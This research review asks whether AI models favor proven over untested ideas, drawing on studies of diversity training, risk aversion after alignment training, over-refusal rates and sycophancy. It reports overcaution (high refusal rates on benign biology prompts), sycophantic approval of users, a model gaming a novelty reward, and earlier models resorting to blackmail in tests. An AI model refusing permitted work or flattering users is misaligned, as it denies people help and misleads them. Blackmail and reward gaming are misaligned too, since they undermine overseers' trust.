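Giving a model a persona, such as "liberal" or "German", doesn't make its answers more varied when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted how many of 193 survey questions a model gave the same answer to every time. The average across ten personas was about 10, the same as with no persona. For models fine-tuned separately for each group, it was 2.5. Personas chosen to mirror a population also may not be best for brainstorming, because the set of personas that represents a population best need not produce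 the widest range of ideas, *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) concludes.

### Rewarding variety during training

Prompting relies on the user, but developers can change what training rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DARLING. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. The method then multiplies each answer's quality score by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when fewer of the other answers share its meaning. Good answers that differ from the rest therefore get the highest reward, while bad answers gain little from being different.

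They trained two Llama assistants this way and compared them with copies trained on quality alone. The table shows how many distinct answers each model gave on average in a test of variety, and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a fixed set of alternatives.

| | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | |
| Before | 5.28 | 32% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 49% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55% |
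| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | |
| Before | 2.95 | 45% |
| Quality only | 2.31 | 73% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80% |

The drop from 5.28 to 2.08 is also good evidence that rewarding quality alone can narrow a model, since the two trained copies of the 8B model started from the same point. Adding a reward for variety undid the narrowing and improved average quality. The only sign of a drawback was on a set of hard prompts, where the 8B model's win rate was 31% with DARLING and 34% when rewarded for quality alone, a difference within the margin of error.

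In one example, a user shopping for a leather wallet asks which store to check first, and asks for a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy, a smaller specialist brand, twice, but nobody checked whether these suggestions led to better wallets. The model also explained each choice at length, although the user had asked it not to.

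The effect of rewarding variety depends on how variety is defined. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, a model working on math problems learned to get the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method from other researchers that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

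### Does reasoning restore variety?

Olmo 3's reasoning model gave final answers about as uniform as the ordinary assistant's, even though it works through a problem first and could consider unusual options along the way. When Karouzos and colleagues switched the reasoning off, variety stayed the same on nearly every task, while accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points. Answers became slightly more varied only for stories and a test of following precise instructions. The narrowing was already in the model's learned probabilities, so a user can't undo it by asking for a quick answer.

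This doesn't settle the question for larger models, and the studies of scientific ideas by Bao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues gave mixed results on reasoning. The effect of reasoning probably depends on what a model does with the extra steps. The three-step prompt that helped GPT-4o included an instruction to make its ideas different from one another, which reasoning toward a single best answer doesn't require.

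### Why a repetitive model may still praise an unusual idea

When the founder asks for ways to charge, payment by results is one possible answer, y, and its low probability under π_ref counts against it. When the founder describes payment by results and asks for an opinion, the idea is part of the request, x. The possible answers are then reactions to the idea, such as "this could work well" or "this is too risky", and typicality bias favors the most typical reaction.

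The most typical reaction to an idea may well be praise. Suppose the reference model responds with encouragement 60% of the time, a neutral assessment 30% of the time and discouragement 10% of the time, and raters consider all three equally useful. With α = β, encouragement rises to 78% and discouragement falls to 2%. The same bias that keeps an idea off the founder's list could then make the model praise it more reliably, which would fit the AI judges that gave nearly every research idea a fairly good score.

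The formula strengthens whatever lean the reference model already has toward a recommendation. If that model would recommend the subscription 60% of the time and payment by results 40%, and the two are equally good, setting α = β changes the split to 69% and 31%. If the reference model had leaned toward payment by results, the same training would have favored the untested plan. The direction of the lean must come from something other than the formula, such as the text the model learned from, the raters' views on what makes good advice, or caution about risk.

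## Does safety training make AI wary of untested ideas?

Researchers have hardly tested directly whether safety training makes models wary of untested ideas, so the answer is still unclear. Developers train models to avoid harm, and a model that learned this too broadly might treat any untested idea as a danger and favor proven options. Training on examples of ethical behavior has made some small models much more cautious with money.

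### How the caution would spread

The hypothesis combines three claims, each with its own prediction.

| Claim | Prediction | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn to refuse or hedge when a request could cause harm | They also refuse some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones | Many |
| Models treat an untested idea as potentially harmful because nobody knows its effects | They hedge more about an untested plan than about an equally promising proven one | Almost none |
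| Caution learned on dangerous requests spreads to ordinary advice | Safety training makes the same model more cautious about matters such as pricing | Mostly with gambles |

Most of the evidence on the last claim concerns risk aversion, which means preferring a sure payment to a gamble that pays more on average. Gambles are an imperfect stand-in for untested ideas because their odds are known, while nobody knows how likely payment by results is to work for dental software. Economists call uncertainty about the odds ambiguity, and a person can dislike either ambiguity or known risk without disliking the other. The founder could also try the plan with three clinics first and drop it if it failed, which a one-off gamble doesn't allow.

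### What alignment training did to risk preferences

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) ran the most detailed experiment, in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They gave 50 models five tasks that measure attitudes to risk and found large, fairly stable differences between models. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the approved answer is a refusal.

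Mistral changed the most:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Allocation to a stock market fund instead of Treasury bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

In the betting task, the model had a 67% chance of losing its stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet gained about 16 cents on average, so Mistral gave up about 71 cents of expected winnings by betting less. With $100 to bet, the average stake fell from $58.75 to zero.

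A 10% rise in scores on ethics questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the task. But this estimate comes from only five models, and Mistral's ethics scores changed the most. GPT-4o already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly, and its risk-taking barely changed.

Mistral's results are also unusual. Before the extra training, it got 47% to 56% of the ethics questions right, about what guessing would score, since each question had two possible answers. The training may have taught it how to answer such questions more than it changed its values. Its score on a separate sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, which didn't happen to the other models. In the betting task, the retrained Mistral bet nothing even when told to love risk. Ouyang and colleagues see this as a lasting aversion to risk, but the model could also have been stuck on one answer.

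Versions of Mistral trained on only one kind of example are more informative. When told to love risk, the version trained only on harmlessness bet $9.00, compared with $8.16 for the original model. Learning to decline dangerous requests evidently didn't prevent it from taking risks when told to.

The first version of the paper, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), used a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The original Mistral bet an average of $6.98 out of $10. The version trained for harmlessness bet exactly $5 all 100 times, the version trained for helpfulness averaged $4.98, and the version trained on all three qualities averaged $1.82. If models learned caution from being trained to refuse dangerous requests, harmlessness training should have had a larger effect than helpfulness training, but the two effects were nearly the same. Betting exactly half every time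 also looks more like a default answer than a considered attitude to risk.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the reward used in alignment training may favor safe answers. That could be true of commercial models, but their experiment used supervised fine-tuning on examples, which involves no reward. A useful control would have been a copy of Mistral trained on 178 examples about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, to show how much any small amount of training changes its bets. All five models were already assistants, so the experiment tested extra alignment training, not the training that turned them into assistants.

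### Cautious forecasts

Ouyang and colleagues also used Mistral to score passages from transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls between 2015 and 2019. The scores ran from −1 to +1, based on whether the company planned to cut or raise its capital spending. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmlessness version and 0.001 for the version trained on all three qualities.

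They conclude that too much alignment produces overly cautious forecasts and could lead to severe underinvestment. However, the scale gives a zero both for "no change" and for "no information is provided", so a model that has become stricter about what a text supports, but no more pessimistic, would also average close to zero. In a further test on 500 transcripts, all five retrained models gave scores near zero, including GPT-4o, whose attitude to risk had hardly changed. This is more consistent with a change in how the models answer than with a general fear of risk.

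The effect on accuracy is unclear too. Scores from the versions trained on a single quality had a stronger statistical link with later spending than the original's scores did, while the link for the fully trained version was not significant. But the choice of version made almost no difference to the fit of the full statistical model, which included other company data and explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version's scores it used.

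### Do other models show the same?

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared base models with the assistants built from them, using a 13-item questionnaire from financial planning. A higher total score means more tolerance for risk. One item offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles that range up to a 5% chance of $100,000.

| | No instruction | Told to be bold | Told to be cautious |
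|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, assistant | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Without instructions, both assistants were slightly more cautious than their base models, but all four scores were in the questionnaire's "average" band. Post-training had a much larger effect on how far the models followed instructions than on their default caution. Both assistants became bolder than their base models when told to be bold, which suggests that alignment training doesn't make a model permanently cautious.

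Part of the difference could come from the base model's more erratic answers, since a model that answers partly at random will tend to score near the middle. When the models chose between lotteries, the best-fitting theory of risk preference predicted 94% of the Llama assistant's choices but only 70% of the base model's.

Tests of newer models are harder to interpret because they rarely include a version from before safety training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was risk-neutral for gambles worth around $10 but risk-averse for larger ones. Two less advanced open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The paper leaves open whether the frontier models learned this pattern through extensive post-training or picked it up from human behavior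 in their training data, since people also become more cautious as the stakes rise.

A model can also be cautious about one kind of risk and relaxed about another. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), most Anthropic models were relatively tolerant of risk on a survey about activities such as whitewater rafting, but relatively averse to it in lotteries. They may be open to new experiences but careful with money. If so, researchers can't use a model's lottery choices to infer its attitude to an odd research idea.

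Gemini 2.5 Pro was cautious on both tests, and its answer about rafting contained a reference to "core programming" based on "safety and risk avoidance". This is weak evidence that safety training caused the caution, because it is the model's own account of its behavior. Grok 4.20 was consistently tolerant of risk, which shows at least that a modern assistant need not be cautious.

### Refusals of harmless requests

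Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, but the rate depends heavily on the test. XSTest is a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest questions. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests.

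Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. We can't tell from a blocked request how cautious the model's advice would have been.

Biologists have more reason than most users to complain about refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 benign prompts about biological research, which the researchers gave to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of the full set, which also includes riskier prompts, so developers evidently make very different choices about what to refuse. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but 91.7% is high enough to obstruct ordinary work.

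These results support the claim that caution spreads to requests that look dangerous, but they don't show that it spreads to requests that are merely new. None of the tests varies whether the idea in a request is proven, and none includes a request like the founder's question about pricing. An AI may well refuse to help with a standard laboratory method for handling a virus as readily as with a novel one, so a scientist working on pathogens could lose a useful adviser whether or not their idea is conventional.

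### Can trained caution reach ordinary advice?

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious and tested how far the caution spread. The training was meant to improve safety, since an AI agent with bad goals might accept a modest payment from humans instead of gambling on seizing power, but only if it dislikes risk enough.

They wanted a specific degree of caution, in which the value of gaining x dollars is

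u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x), where x is the payoff in dollars, is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.684. The sure payment with the same value as the flip is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent with these preferences would take $39 over the coin flip, but the coin flip over $37. Though cautious, it would still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

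Dhoot and colleagues described this character in a short text, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They then trained two Gemma and two Qwen models to answer open-ended questions as if they had been given that text. They left out questions that listed two options with numerical odds so they could use those as a test.

Both Gemma models applied the caution to the unfamiliar format. It carried over strongly from money to computing time, but more weakly to saving lives and to money for a user, the test closest to giving advice. The Qwen models learned less of the character overall, but kept their caution better than conventionally trained models when the form of the decision changed.

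There were also side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to check for the right degree of caution. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over larger, later ones. This preference could bias them against untested ideas, which often take time to produce results, though nobody tested this.

So training can make a model cautious in general, but Dhoot and colleagues were trying to do that, and safety training usually has a narrower target. Dhoot and colleagues found that statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better on all four models than rules of the form "whenever this happens, do that". By that logic, training a model to be a careful character may affect its business advice more than training it to refuse a list of dangerous requests.

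Research on other kinds of alignment training is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas, in which earlier models had sometimes resorted to actions such as blackmail. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training in one setting can therefore affect behavior in a very different one, but in this study it spread good conduct rather than a reluctance to try new things.

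OpenAI's results give less support to the idea that training spreads. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

*The Missing Half* (2026) comes closest to testing whether training a model to refuse makes it more cautious in general. Training on refusals greatly reduced other risky behavior in two small Qwen3 models but hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the effect can differ between models, a finding about Mistral's bets is weak evidence of what Claude or GPT will advise a founder.

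### What developers ask for

A model can act cautiously and still discuss untested ideas openly. An AI agent running the founder's billing system should not move every clinic to payment by results on its own initiative, but it can still argue that the founder should try the plan.

Anthropic draws this distinction in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In the January 2026 version, it wants Claude to be able to reach novel and controversial conclusions when exploring a question, but to keep a very strong default toward conventional behavior when acting. Anthropic also treats needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as failures. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean toward respecting the user's choice.

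OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a 2025 version, reaffirms that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom in explaining the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists being creative and expressing uncertainty among the rules in the 2025 version. A model could follow both by suggesting an unusual plan and adding that nobody has tried it.

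If models do favor proven ideas in their advice, it is probably not because developers asked for it. More likely, caution meant for the model's own actions also affects its recommendations to people who are free to take risks. These documents describe what developers want, though, and the high refusal rates in biology show that models don't always turn out that way.

### Other explanations for the same caution

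At least three other causes could make a model favor proven ideas. Pretraining text contains far more about methods people have used for years than about untried ones. Raters may prefer advice that sounds familiar and balanced. Developers also train models not to make false claims, which could lead a model to hedge about an untested idea because there is little evidence to cite. That hedging may be accurate, and it is useful to tell the founder that nobody has tested the idea. But the lack of testing doesn't by itself show that the founder shouldn't try it.

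Existing results don't settle whether safety training makes AI wary of untested ideas. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama models suggests that the preference for inaction comes from post-training, but it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses, so safety training is unlikely to explain that gap.

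To separate the explanations, researchers could teach one base model to follow instructions using ordinary examples, then make four copies. Each copy would get the same amount of a different kind of further training: human ratings, factual accuracy, refusals of dangerous requests, or unrelated text as a control. Every version would then choose between pairs of invented plans with the same stated costs and expected benefits, only one of which has a track record. Swapping which plan has the track record would cancel out any preference for the plans themselves.

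| Cause of the lean toward proven plans | Where it should appear |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | In the base model and every copy |
| Raters' taste | In the copy trained on ratings, even without safety examples |
| Training against false claims | In the copy trained for accuracy, mainly as doubts about the evidence |
| Safety training | In the copy trained on refusals, most strongly when a plan could hurt someone |

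The researchers could measure how much better the untested plan has to be before each copy recommends it. They should also include untested plans that are conventional and well-tested plans that are unconventional, since a model could object to a plan for either reason. Some questions should offer a small, cheap trial. If a model advises the founder against trying payment by results with three willing clinics, concern for evidence alone would not explain its advice, because the trial would produce evidence.

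## When does AI encourage new or eccentric ideas instead?

AI often encourages a user's own eccentric idea, because models tend to agree with the user. This encourages bad ideas as much as good ones. AI has also produced surprising ideas of its own, and in 2026 it settled several mathematical questions in ways that many experts had not expected. But a computer can check whether a mathematical idea works, and few people who ask for advice can rely on a similar check.

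### How often do models take the user's side?

A user asked whether it was all right to hang trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The top reply on Reddit explained that the park expected visitors to take their trash home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's reply called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The example comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgments with those of 11 models. Four of the models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from other companies. The researchers calculated the share of replies that approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

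| Requests | Number | People approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the voters judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as faking a signature | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

The 87% is based on reading the paper's "48%" gap as percentage points, as its chart labels suggest. It also counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests. So the models didn't praise everything, but when they took a side, they usually sided with the user. The second row shows 0% because the researchers chose posts whose authors Reddit voters had condemned. The result held when they used crowd workers' judgments instead.

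A gap between models' and people's judgments can have causes other than sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that models' moral judgments differ from people's even without it. For example, GPT-4o might approve of trash in a tree no matter who hung it there. A better test is to describe the same dispute from each side in turn and see whether the model supports both.

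### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit voters had condemned their behavior, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of that behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

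In the three experiments, people who received approval felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew the other person and remembered what happened. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

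These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because readers often took a neutral reply as approval. A founder with an untested plan might therefore read a balanced list of pros and cons as a yes.

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgment. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so a founder could easily mistake praise for an independent assessment.

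None of this was about new ideas. The study included cases such as lying about when documents were sent, but no business plans or scientific theories. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) is more relevant because its scoring guide counts strong praise for weak or incorrect work, and exaggeration of its originality, as signs of sycophancy. But the guide is only a list of what to look for. The leniency of AI reviewers toward research ideas suggests that the same generosity extends to ideas, though those reviewers usually weren't talking to the person whose idea it was.

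### "My idea" and "an idea"

Several experiments have found that a model's sycophancy depends partly on how the user's input is phrased or framed. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question, and more sycophantic still when the statement was in the first person. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models were more sycophantic when a user gave feedback in conversation than when the same exchange was presented as an evaluation task.

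*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a plain statement of the user's opinion produced most of the effect, while the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. The study then changed "I believe" to "they believe" to test the hypothesis that models would agree less with an absent third person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that first-person wording draws more agreement. It also sorts the ways a user can present an opinion into 21 types, which differ, for example, in how confident the user sounds and how much is at stake.

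An invented example shows why this matters for new ideas. A tester asks a model about the two pricing plans in three ways and scores each reply from −4 (strongly for the subscription) to +4 (strongly for payment by results).

| What the founder writes | Score |
|---|---|
| "My plan is to charge by results. What do you think?" | +2.0 |
| "My plan is to charge a subscription. What do you think?" | −3.0 |
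| "Which is better, a subscription or payment by results?" | −0.5 |

The formulas from *Advising or Convincing?* give −0.5 for the model's own view, a mild lean toward the subscription, and 2.5 for the effect of whose plan it is. A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that AI encourages untested plans, while one who used only the third would conclude the opposite. Such differences in wording probably explain some of the disagreement between studies of AI advice.

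The tendency to side with the user may also explain why the models in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas favored inaction, while the models responding to Reddit posts approved of so many actions. Many of the Reddit posters had already acted, so siding with them meant endorsing an action, but a person who is still undecided has no position for the model to support.

"My plan" implies that the founder thought of the plan and probably likes it, but founders can also doubt their own ideas. If the founder writes "I came up with this, but I suspect it's foolish", a model that goes along with stated opinions will agree that it's foolish, while a model that protects the user's feelings will say it isn't. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". So sycophancy won't reliably help someone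 who lacks confidence in an unusual idea, and it could lead them to abandon it.

The experiments on wording have mostly used factual claims, opinions and personal problems. A direct test would compare an untested plan with an established one and vary only who is said to have thought of each. Until someone runs that test, the founder can do a rough version by asking about the two plans in separate chats, presenting each as a stranger's idea.

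### What have developers changed?

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mentions the best-known correction, which came in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a model update for being too sycophantic. Withdrawing an update does not remove the pressure that produced it. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons between answers, which found that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%. That advantage is small in any one comparison, but training on many thousands of them repeatedly rewards matching the user's beliefs. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tested eight models, also found that preference data reward sycophancy and that it is hard to remove.

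Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, because users like it and come back for it. The withdrawn update suggests that developers will tolerate only so much, since flattery can become obvious enough to embarrass the company.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measured moral sycophancy, which is roughly a tendency to side with whoever is asking. It compared the API, the direct connection that software developers and most researchers use, with the chat interface that ordinary users see. These are the rates from the first of three runs:

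| Model | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.3% |

Three of the four models were much more sycophantic in the chat interface than through the API, while DeepSeek's was much less so. Studies that use only the API could therefore badly misjudge what the founder sees in an ordinary chat window. The rates show that sycophancy has not gone away, and that whatever developers add around a model can roughly double or halve it. They aren't comparable with the rates in *Science*, so they don't show whether sycophancy has fallen overall.

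### When AI proved the experts wrong

Sycophancy makes AI support other people's odd ideas. AI can also produce its own, and the best evidence of this comes from mathematics and computer science. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the leading AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems".

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Researchers have known since 1969 that faster methods exist, and they have looked for the smallest possible exponent of n. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, although by 2024 the best known method had only reached about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

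In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs that it works. On November 24, the company released a proof that no method can do better. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion operations, the best possible method takes a billion, and a method with an exponent of 2 would have taken 100 million.

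The proof is roundabout. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the faster method can't exist. The central statement, that the exponent equals 9/4, has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

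The expectation about matrix multiplication that AI overturned was widespread, but it rested on rather little, and a few skeptics had doubted it all along. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, though he saw no strong argument for it. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) suggests that such confidence comes partly from experts finding neat numbers plausible. For example, in one version of the traveling salesman problem, the best guarantee from 1976 on was a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some researchers thought nobody could improve on 1.5, until a team did in 2020, by 1 part in 10³⁶.

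AI also disproved a famous conjecture about multiplying whole numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion binary digits, that saves about one step in three trillion, which is too little to make computers faster in practice.

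Since 1965, the fastest known method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had taken about n log n steps. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that AI has now found the true minimum for the standard theoretical model, which is about n times the square root of log n. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof.

Another of the questions, which Aaronson helped pose in 2007, was whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. The AI proved that the answer is yes, although most specialists had expected it to be no.

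### Are these ideas really new?

Besides the surprising results, AI also proved many things that experts already believed. One result in OpenAI's October release confirmed a conjecture about whether random choices help programs that have very little memory. Aaronson writes that the conjecture's truth was never in serious doubt. Another result proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, and on which specialists had been divided. There is no sign that the models favored unpopular answers over others they could prove.

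Skeptics suspected that AI was mostly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that break a general rule. A search can sometimes find one without much insight. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

In a later count, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 78 of the 372 results in the October release (21%) were counterexamples, which doesn't support the idea that counterexamples dominate.

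The share of counterexamples rules out the simplest argument against AI's originality, but it does not measure how surprising the results are. The proof about matrix multiplication, for example, disproved a popular belief with a general argument, so it would not count as a counterexample.

The other half of the August claim has better support. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both rely on a trick from Sauer's own papers, which the AI applied to two largely unrelated problems. Like many of the research ideas that models propose, this combines existing work, but it still stunned Sauer, who knew the trick best. Other proofs seem to go beyond combining existing work. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that its proof "invents a completely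 new bizarre code".

### What a proof checker adds

These results show that models can produce ideas most experts would have expected to fail. But the models were working under unusual conditions, so it doesn't follow that a model would recommend such an idea to a person.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved 372 (about 9%) at least in part. They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Failed attempts cost little, and a check could discard them. If a strange approach works one time in 1,000, a model that can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a proof checker will identify it. The founder can try only one pricing plan at a time and may wait a year for the result. Without a checker, someone has to guess which of the 1,000 ideas works, and AI judges have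 not been good at making that kind of choice among research ideas.

Even in mathematics, some errors got through where checking was incomplete. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the others and repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

A person with a homemade mathematical theory can also use Lean to guard against flattery, by asking the model for a formal proof instead of an opinion. The person still needs to read the statement that Lean checked, because a model could prove something trivial and present it as the theory. A theory about consciousness or a plan for dental software can't be checked this way, so the user has only the model's opinion, which depends partly on how they phrased the question.

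Researchers could now use the exponent of matrix multiplication to test that opinion. For models whose training data end before October 2026, the data include experts' expectation that the exponent is 2, but not the answer. Researchers could describe a thesis project that aims to prove that the exponent is greater than 2, presenting it to some models as the student's own idea, to others as a colleague's, and to the rest as one of two options beside a safer project. The replies would show how AI advises someone whose unpopular idea is right. Repeating the test with a matching set of unpopular conjectures that turned out to be false would show whether the encouragement depended on the idea.

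## Is conventional advice a problem if it is usually right?

Conventional advice is usually sound for one person making one choice. It can still harm a large group, because nobody finds out whether an untried idea works unless somebody tries it. Nobody has measured how much AI advice adds to that harm. The evidence is mainly mathematical models and studies of how varied chatbots' answers are.

### The case for conventional advice

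Most untried ideas fail. Even the OpenAI model that settled famous mathematical questions in October 2026 failed on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted. An established option comes with evidence, since people have used it for years and know its faults.

Suppose an established option yields 1, and an untried one yields 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The untried option yields 0.3 on average, 0.7 less than the established one. It would need a one-in-three chance of success to match the established option.

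For someone with poor information, a hunch changes little. Say a novice has favorable hunches about 60% of the ideas that would work, but also about 30% of those that wouldn't. An idea the novice favors still has only an 18% chance of success (0.06 / 0.33), which makes the untried option worth 0.55, so the novice should follow the consensus. If an expert has favorable hunches about 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, an idea the expert favors has a 67% chance of success, and the untried option is worth 2. A model that ignores what each person knows and gives both the conventional answer helps the novice but misleads the expert.

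Even researchers who worry that AI narrows people's ideas accept part of this defense. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, calls typical answers "generally useful" and mentions a doctor who asks for a list of possible infections and expects the common ones first. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, concede that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate.

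A consensus can be weaker evidence than it looks, though. Peterson describes information cascades, in which people see what others chose but not why, and copy them instead of acting on what they know themselves. If a thousand software companies charge by subscription mainly because the first ten did, their example provides about as much evidence as ten opinions.

### What one person's trial is worth to everyone else

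Now suppose that 99 other people face the same choice later. If one person tries the untried option and it works, each of the others can switch and gain 2, for a total of 198. With a 10% chance of success, that is an average gain of 19.8, while the person who tries it loses 0.7 on average. An adviser who tells all 100 people to stick with the established option gives each of them sound advice, yet the group ends up 19.1 worse off on average than if one person had tried the other option.

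Encouraging everyone would be no better. If all 100 tried the same idea at once, they would lose 70 on average and learn little more than they would from a single trial. The group needs a few people to experiment, preferably with different ideas.

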